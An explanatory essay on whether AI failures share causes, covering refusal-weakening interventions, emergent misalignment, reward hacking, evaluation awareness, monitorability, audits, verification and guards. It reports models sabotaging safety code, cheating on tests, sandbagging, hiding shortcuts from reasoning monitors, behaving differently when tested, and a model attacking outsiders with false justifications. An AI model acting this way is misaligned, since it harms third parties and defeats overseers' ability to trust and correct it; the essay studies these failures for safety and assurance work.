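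The two jailbreak remedies are written instructions. One shows the model how to set out its thoughts before answering, and the other tells it to examine the image carefully. Either could help a model judge an optical illusion, even if jailbreaks and errors on illusions don't share a cause. A fair control would be to tell the model to look carefully without mentioning harm.

The hallucination remedies change how the model uses its attention or chooses its words, and might make it worse at following any instructions, including an attacker's. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests after each remedy, so it is hard to tell whether a remedy improved a model or only made it refuse more often.

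### When more truthful answers weaken refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) followed up this work in text-only models and found the opposite relation. Two published methods for making models more truthful also made Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answer more harmful requests.

They then looked for a single direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to falsehood. They found one by training a very small add-on to the model on wrong answers, then pushed the model in the opposite direction with increasing strength. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and refusal with two sets of harmful requests.

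| Push away from falsehood | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The table shows an abrupt trade-off. A mild push barely changed anything, but refusal collapsed between strengths 2 and 3. A push of the same size in a random direction would have been a useful control, because a large enough disturbance in any direction might break refusal. General damage can't be the whole explanation, though, since accuracy on TruthfulQA rose.

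Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the probabilities of a wrong answer and a right answer fell. They called a head a hallucination head if switching it off reduced the probability of the wrong answer more than that of the right one. They used the same method to find refusal heads, comparing refusals with harmful answers, and reported a notable overlap between the two groups.

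Part of this overlap may come from the format of the test. In both tasks, the model chose between two options labelled A and B by replying with one letter, so a head that helps to pick a letter could show up in both groups. A third task in the same format, such as arithmetic, would show how much overlap to expect between unrelated abilities. The refusal heads were also identified using requests that the model had already stopped refusing when pushed towards truthfulness, which favours heads that the push affects.

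They then intervened on the 20 heads with the most overlap, and the model answered many more harmful requests. This is good evidence that the intervention disrupted refusal. But they strengthened other heads at the same time, and report the effect only on harmful requests, not on truthfulness. So the experiment doesn't establish that the same 20 heads cause hallucinations.

### How one component can have opposite effects

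Simple geometry shows how both studies can be right about a shared mechanism, even though one found a remedy for both problems and the other found a trade-off.

Suppose a head's output can move in a direction f that makes false answers more likely and a direction r that makes refusal more likely. Both have length 1 and they are 60 degrees apart, so they overlap by a half (f · r = 0.5). Here are three changes a developer could make to the head's output:

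| Change | Effect on falsehood | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| −f | −1 | −0.5 |
| −f + 0.5r | −0.75 | 0 |
| −f + r | −0.5 | +0.5 |

All three repairs act on the same attention head and reduce falsehood, but one weakens refusal, one leaves it unchanged and one strengthens it. Finding a shared component is therefore not enough to predict whether a repair will help with both failures, because the effect depends on the direction of the repair.

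The sudden collapse of refusal also makes sense in this picture if the model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds a threshold. Suppose the signal is normally 1.25 above the threshold, and each unit of push against f lowers it by 0.5. After two units, the signal is still 0.25 above the threshold, so the model still refuses. A third unit takes the signal below the threshold, and the model stops refusing.

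Mahmoud and colleagues developed a way to protect a model's refusal behavior during further training. They identified internal features specific to refusal and, at each training step, removed the part of the update that would have changed them. The model initially answered 0.8% of harmful AdvBench requests. After ordinary training on commonsense questions, it answered 2.9%. After training with the protection, it answered 0.6%, and its accuracy on commonsense questions was slightly higher than after ordinary training.

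The protection made more difference when a tenth of the training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. The model then answered 55.2% of the AdvBench requests without protection and 4.0% with it. Protecting randomly chosen features instead gave 40.0%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right ones. Careful engineering can therefore reduce the trade-off in these models. However, Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repeat the strong push towards truthfulness with refusal protected, so it isn't clear how much of that gain would remain.

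In *When Thinking Backfires*, a study of mathematical reasoning, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified neurons associated with refusal and switched them off. This made the models both easier to misuse and less reliable. The share of harmful requests they answered rose by about 13 percentage points, and their accuracy in mathematics fell by about 18. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the share of harmful requests answered by about 2 points and accuracy in mathematics by about 7.

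When Yan and colleagues trained eight models on a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, harmful answers rose by about 5 points on average. Control models trained to copy text from the same problems without solving them showed almost no change. Further experiments suggested that the increase came from a particular style of reasoning in the solutions, such as looking for quick confirmation of a first guess. Training on solutions in this style increased harmful answers in all eight models, while training on solutions without it decreased them in five. Developers who want to improve a model's mathematics may therefore be able to avoid much of the increase in harmful answers by changing the worked solutions.

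### Different kinds of hallucination

So far "hallucination" has covered optical illusions, popular misconceptions and questions that have no answer. These may have little in common inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of false statement about people and things.

A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person called Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". One paper calls this an unassociated hallucination. It calls the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago an associated hallucination, because the model has learned to link Obama with Chicago from how often the two names appear together. In the paper's example, the same link gives the right answer when the question is where Obama studied.

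The study sorted the errors by blocking the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama-3-8B, this gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. The split depends on the cut-off, but interventions on the name itself and on the last word of the prompt also showed that associated hallucinations worked much like correct answers.

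Associated hallucinations are hard to detect from a model's internal numbers. The best detector that used them scored 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only 0.69 on associated ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Those internal numbers seem to show whether the model is recalling something rather than whether it is right.

Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to decline questions that had led to one kind of hallucination, while keeping its correct answers. These are the shares of new questions it declined:

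| Trained to decline | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

The model declined 28% of the questions that had produced associated hallucinations, but the last column shows that it declined questions it had answered correctly just as often. The training hadn't helped it recognise associated hallucinations and had only made it more reluctant to answer in general. A developer who reported a single hallucination rate would miss this general reluctance.

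The frequency of each kind of hallucination also varies with how well known the subject is. Among the least-known subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the best-known, the figures were 34% and 14%. A remedy could therefore do well in tests on obscure facts and still leave many of the errors that ordinary users encounter.

This weakens any general claim that hallucinations and jailbreaks share a cause. Jin and colleagues studied visual errors and Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly popular misconceptions, so both results may hold for the errors each group examined. Even the decision not to answer may involve more than one mechanism. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish admitting ignorance from refusing a harmful request, and their experiments cover only admitting ignorance.

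### When training on bad code changes other behaviour

A misaligned model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. In 2025, researchers found that training a model to do one narrow task badly could make it misaligned in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples were only about code. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of ordinary questions, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

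In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So the flawed code wasn't enough by itself. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples show an assistant harming a user who trusts it.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests. Like jailbroken models, these did what they were asked but seldom volunteered anything malicious. By contrast, the models trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions, so a test that measures only refusal would have missed most of the problem.

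*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that emergent misalignment was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, showed almost none. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the answers from the insecure-code version of the Qwen model were incoherent. They got a stronger effect, with fewer incoherent answers, by training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, even in models with only half a billion weights. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to be real, but insecure code triggers it rather unreliably.

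### A character or a loss of training?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the mechanism behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any one time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

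After models were trained on harmful code, one internal feature stood out. Researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active in passages about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the misalignment. This suggests that training on harmful code makes a model more likely to act like a character who would write it.

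A rival explanation is that further training makes a model forget some of its earlier safety training, since learning anything new can disturb what a network has already learned. Yan and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to such forgetting, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes it as an erosion of alignment. Forgetting probably contributes, but it doesn't explain the control results very well. Training on the same code with an educational request should cause about as much forgetting, and a model that had only lost its safety training should comply with harmful requests more readily than the emergently misaligned models did.

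The newest evidence also fits the persona account slightly better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of misaligned models with those of the models they came from, and concluded that further training reuses functions the neurons acquired in the original training. The two explanations can overlap, however, because a model that loses its safety training may fall back on characters it learned earlier. Comparing neurons in this way can also help auditors find hidden behaviour.

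### Cheating on tests

The insecure-code experiments used data that researchers had designed to be harmful. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) reported a similar effect from a failure that arises in ordinary training. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses for its own models. The model earned a reward when its code passed a set of tests, and it could cheat, for instance by making the test program stop early and report success.

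The researchers first gave the model documents describing such tricks, and chose tasks where the tricks would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks.

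In another experiment, the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost all the time, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. This result agrees with the educational control in the insecure-code experiment. In both cases, the model still produced the defective work, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared once the context made that work legitimate.

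These experiments are probably the best evidence that one change inside a language model can cause different kinds of failure. Code that only appears to pass its tests is a reliability failure, and sabotage of a safety project could do serious harm. The most effective repair stopped the sabotage but not the cheating, so a developer would still have to fix the tests.

### Do unrelated concepts share neurons?

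A more general explanation would cover accidents and attacks in every kind of network. In early studies of image classifiers, researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

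If so, activating one concept would slightly activate others, and an attacker could exploit this. Suppose 40 concepts each leak 0.05 units into the model's signal that a request is harmless. In ordinary text, some leaks are positive and some negative, so they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.05 × √40 ≈ 0.3. An attacker who picks words so that every leak has the same sign gets a total of 0.05 × 40 = 2. The same flaw would then cause small random errors in normal use and large errors under attack, much as random noise and adversarial examples can cross the same boundary in an image classifier.

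*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in late 2026, casts doubt on the first step of this explanation. The study examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about a Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

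In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons in early image classifiers were hard to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the design of one such network made nearly all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, with no change in its size or training data. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons in language models are also predictable and can be described concisely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

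*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes this view. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A computation that involves so many neurons may be hard to understand even if each neuron is easy to understand.

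The 1% figure makes it less likely that mixed neurons explain most ordinary errors. It is weaker evidence against their role in attacks, because if a thousand neurons contribute to a token, 1% is still ten neurons, and an attacker can search for prompts where those ten matter.

Concepts can also interfere outside the neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their contributions must overlap there even if each neuron has only one meaning. Mahmoud and colleagues reported an overlap between hallucination and refusal in attention heads, which a count of mixed neurons doesn't cover. The 1% figure is also compatible with the finding that some neurons serve both mathematics and refusal, because those neurons might do one general job that both tasks need, such as following an instruction closely.

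A direct test would compare the rates of ordinary errors and successful attacks in two equally capable models that differ in how much their concepts overlap. If overlap is a shared cause, both rates should be lower in the model with less overlap.

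## Proofs and inspection of internals as assurance

Researchers can switch off parts of a small open model as often as they like, whereas an engineer deciding whether a drone or software agent is fit for use often has only a record of its behavior in tests. That record shows which failures occurred, but it can't establish whether they share a cause or whether a repair has removed that cause.

### What behaviour leaves open

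Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training may have removed the cause, or the newer models may have noticed that they were in a test. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect the same good behaviour outside the laboratory.

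Dangerous inputs can also be too rare for tests to find. If an agent does something dangerous on one request in ten million, a test with 10,000 requests has about a one in a thousand chance of catching it. At 100 million requests a day, the agent would do it about ten times a day, and an attacker who searches for the right request may find it sooner.

Awareness of being tested is now common in the most capable models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

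Anthropic looks inside the model for evidence that test awareness affects its behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. It also criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

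An intervention could supply that estimate. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment that suppressed internal features linked to test awareness. The model then misbehaved more in some tests, so its good behaviour had partly depended on noticing that it was being tested, which nobody could have established from the transcripts alone.

### Bounds on a neural network

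Neural-network verification replaces a sample of inputs with a proof about every input in some region. Suppose a drone has a tiny network that judges from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, whether a landing spot is clear. A positive score means "clear":

score = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.2

The readings are 1.0 and 0.5, and each may be off by up to 0.1. Interval bounds follow the smallest and largest possible values through the network:

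- x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
- Both limits are positive, so max(0, x₁ − x₂) has the same range.
- Doubling and subtracting 0.2 gives a score between 0.4 and 1.2.

The score can't become negative anywhere in this region, so neither sensor noise nor an attacker can change the answer without moving a reading by more than 0.1. In the experiments with flipped bits and altered pictures, attackers did far more damage than random changes did because they could pick the worst case. A proof that covers the worst case removes this advantage.

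The method can fail to prove things that are true. Take a different network:

score = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − 0.4

When x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, this score is always 0.1. Interval bounds give 0.9 to 1.1 for the first term and 0.4 to 0.6 for the second, which puts the score between −0.1 and 0.3. This range is too wide because the method lets the two terms vary independently, although both depend on x₁. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to be useful.

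Exact methods avoid the slack by splitting each max(0, ·) into two cases, according to whether the value inside is positive. But 300 such units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the exact problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their solver ruled out most combinations without examining them and verified properties of 300-unit networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks take only a few numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed.

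Image networks are harder to verify because they have thousands of inputs. VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between verification programs, has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but only for selected pictures and very small changes. Proving robustness for most pictures is difficult even in small networks. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to be verifiable by a program. It classified about 53% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the program could prove about 35% safe against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 256. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% right, so training for verification greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

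Language models pose a larger problem and also a different one, because the properties to be proved are hard to define. "Within 0.1" has no obvious counterpart for a sentence, since adding a single "not" can reverse its meaning. To prove that a model refuses all harmful requests, somebody would first have to define "harmful request" mathematically.

### A guarantee from noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to get guarantees for large image classifiers without tracing bounds through them. They make many noisy copies of a picture, let the classifier label each one and take a majority vote. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, no change to the picture shorter than

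−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

can overturn the vote. This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used as an approximation for ordinary classifiers. For the vote it is a theorem. With noise of strength 0.1 and 1% of the copies wrong, no attacker can change the result with an alteration shorter than 0.23.

The vote turns accuracy in Gaussian noise into a defence against small attacks, which a classifier without the vote can't do, so here one repair serves both properties. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee 49% of the answers against changes of length 0.5. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because they estimated μ from a sample of noisy copies. Classifying thousands of copies of each picture is also slow for a moving vehicle.

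All these proofs cover only the region the engineer specified, so a classifier with a perfect certificate against small input changes may still fail in fog.

### One proof against crashes and break-ins

Shared causes are clearer in conventional software. Suppose a drone's program reserves 16 bytes of memory for a waypoint's name and doesn't check the length of what is entered. If someone enters a 20-byte name, the last four bytes overwrite whatever is stored next. A long name entered by accident will probably crash the program, but an attacker can choose those four bytes so that the program jumps to the attacker's own instructions. The missing check therefore makes the program unreliable and insecure and, because the program controls a drone, unsafe.

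Checking the length of each name while the program runs stops the break-in, but if the program halts when a name is too long, an attacker can still crash it by sending one. A proof that the program finishes normally on every input rules out both the break-in and the crash.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proofs concern the compiled code, which is what the machine runs, so a bug in the compiler can't undermine them. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. The researchers turned these tests into formal statements, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs.

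The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's report on the project (2026). People won't read them and don't need to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects any invalid step. Writing proofs is therefore an unusually suitable task for language models, even though they are unreliable.

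The attempt to write proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, similar to the error triggered by the long waypoint name. Fuzzing missed these bugs because, like testing in general, it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees hold only for 239 particular ways into the libraries, within a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what two companies believe to be the first published proof that covers a whole x86 program of a common type on Linux.

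### The kernel and the helicopter

A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. If a drone accepts a new flight plan from anyone who sends one, an attacker can redirect it without a memory error. This is a logic bug, a conflict between what the software does and the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can exclude them only if someone first writes down the rules.

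seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its proof shows that the code does what its specification describes, and further proofs show that a program cannot change memory it has no permission to change. This work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Verifying 123 software libraries went much faster, but most of those proofs rule out crashes and memory errors without showing that the program gives the right answer.

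DARPA, the American military research agency, put seL4 into aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a February 2017 flight in Arizona in which an autonomous Boeing helicopter flew its mission while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

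The engineers had verified only part of the software on board. They had divided the software into compartments, and the kernel isolated the compromised compartment from the rest. The kernel would also isolate a camera program that failed by accident, so the proof protects against both attacks and accidental faults. It doesn't restore the camera, though, so a mission that needed pictures would still fail.

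Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as the model describes, so a proof no longer applies if radiation or a Rowhammer attack flips a bit in the kernel's memory. Even a flight controller with perfect memory safety will execute a neural network's bad decision without any fault.

### Auditors with more access

For networks too large to verify, the main alternative is an audit by people who can look inside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

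| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Trying prompts and recording answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | More efficient searches for bad answers |
| White-box | Weights and internal values | Stronger attacks, experiments on mechanisms, further training |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a failure to its origin, and choosing better tests |

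Casper and colleagues argue for the deeper levels of access partly because such access helps auditors find failures. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt most increases the probability of a harmful answer, while an auditor without them has to guess. Further training can also bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't show. An auditor with deeper access who finds two failures can also check whether they come from the same component or the same batch of training data, which is the use most relevant to shared causes. Companies object that more access makes the weights easier to steal. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises, or through an interface that lets them experiment on the weights without receiving a copy.

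Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how much access to a model helps auditors. They trained a language model on documents about the supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited others that training had never rewarded. The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, and this single cause produced odd habits in recipes, poems and computer code that would have looked unrelated to an outsider.

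Four teams who didn't know this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed. This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues well, but four teams is a small sample, and because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. Searching the training data for strange documents is much easier than interpreting billions of weights, and it may explain much of the three teams' success.

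Access to internals guarantees nothing by itself. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game with ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. One team trained models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably, even with methods that used the models' internals. Further training on a correct demonstration restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it worked better as a remedy for sandbagging than as a way to detect it.

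Inspection also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to plant weaknesses that ordinary tests can't find. For one simple type of model, even an auditor with the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell the altered model from a clean one, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than a proof, however much access the auditors had.

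### Assessors inside the companies

Outside auditors gained much more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

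monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe what such assessors might check. Developers now rely mainly on AI monitors to supervise the agents they use internally, and often build the monitors from their own models. An embedded assessor would test claims such as that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a rogue agent and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last claim is where a shared cause could do the most harm, because an agent and a monitor built from the same model may have the same flaw. Nobody outside the company can easily see whether they share a model, so this is a good example of a question for which access matters more than the number of tests.

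### Written reasoning is a poor substitute

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it takes much less effort than analysing neurons. This reasoning is another output, even though it looks like a view of the internal mechanism, and training can change it without changing what the model does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The accident illustrates why Google doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

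A model's stated reasons may also fail to explain its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 into simulated copies of the test in which it had attacked outsiders. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who accepted the model's stated reasons would attribute the attacks to a factual mistake, and might try to fix the problem by telling the model more clearly what was real.

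This problem will probably grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many properties that monitoring depends on were already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

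### Guards in place of trust

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls, think much of this effort is misdirected. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and should shift back.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) gives their reasons at greater length. Critical systems may need failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, and testing alone can't demonstrate that. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 drones flying day and night would take 34 years, and the count would restart after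 any significant change to the software.

Engineers normally close this gap by understanding how a component works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to place as little trust in the AI component as possible and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that prevent or limit harm when it goes wrong. Researchers who take the "trustworthiness perspective" instead try to assure the AI component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most systems need some of both.

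For the delivery drone, a guard could be a small conventional program that lets the neural network steer only inside an approved corridor. The guard works the same way whether fog, a flipped bit or an adversarial pattern on a roof causes the network to steer outside the corridor. It can therefore limit the harm from several failures that share no mechanism, without anyone having to identify which one occurred.

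A proof makes such a guard much more valuable. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, showed that

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex part fails) × P(guard has any flaw)

If the network makes a dangerous move on one flight in 1,000, and engineers judge there is a 1% chance that the guard has a flaw, the risk is at most one in 100,000 per flight. Engineers can't normally multiply two failure rates like this, because a difficult situation may make both parts fail at once. They can here because whether the guard has a flaw is settled before take-off and doesn't depend on the weather.

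If an attacker can make the network fail on every flight, the first factor rises to one, but the risk is still at most 1%. A guard that fails rarely, say on one dangerous move in 10,000, would not give this protection, because an attacker who discovered its flaw could trigger it every time. The 1% is the weak point in this calculation, since it is a judgement about how good the proof and its assumptions are.

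The hardest objection to guards is that they need information about the world. A corridor check works only if the drone knows its position, so a false satellite signal can give both the guard and the network the wrong position. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them, which usually requires more machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, concede that the accuracy of a learned model of the surroundings can't be assured. In their longer paper, they suggest using diverse sensors and several layers of defence to reduce dependence on such a model.

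Software agents raise the same difficulty. A simple program can stop an agent from deleting a database or sending money to an unknown account, but it can't judge whether an email is misleading. That takes another language model, which may share the agent's flaws. Guards therefore look strongest where engineers can state the unacceptable outcome simply and measure it independently. The helicopter's kernel met both conditions, because enforcing the rule "this program may not write to that memory" requires no perception.

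### Assurance cases and what defeats them

Proofs, audits and guards each support only part of the claim that a system is fit for use. An assurance case is a structured argument that joins these parts. It starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "the drone can complete its mission safely", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Regulators of safety-critical systems often require assurance cases.

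A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates the argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small drone. The claim is that "the battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight", and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated."

The example also shows why Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want the steps of an argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose the monitor shows 60% and the flight needs 40%. It doesn't follow that the battery will last, unless the monitor is accurate. Adding that premise makes the argument valid and shows the engineers what further evidence they need. An old sensor, a wrong setting or an attacker who falsifies the reading would make that premise false. If the safety and security cases both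 rest on it, the engineers have found a shared weak point before anything has failed.

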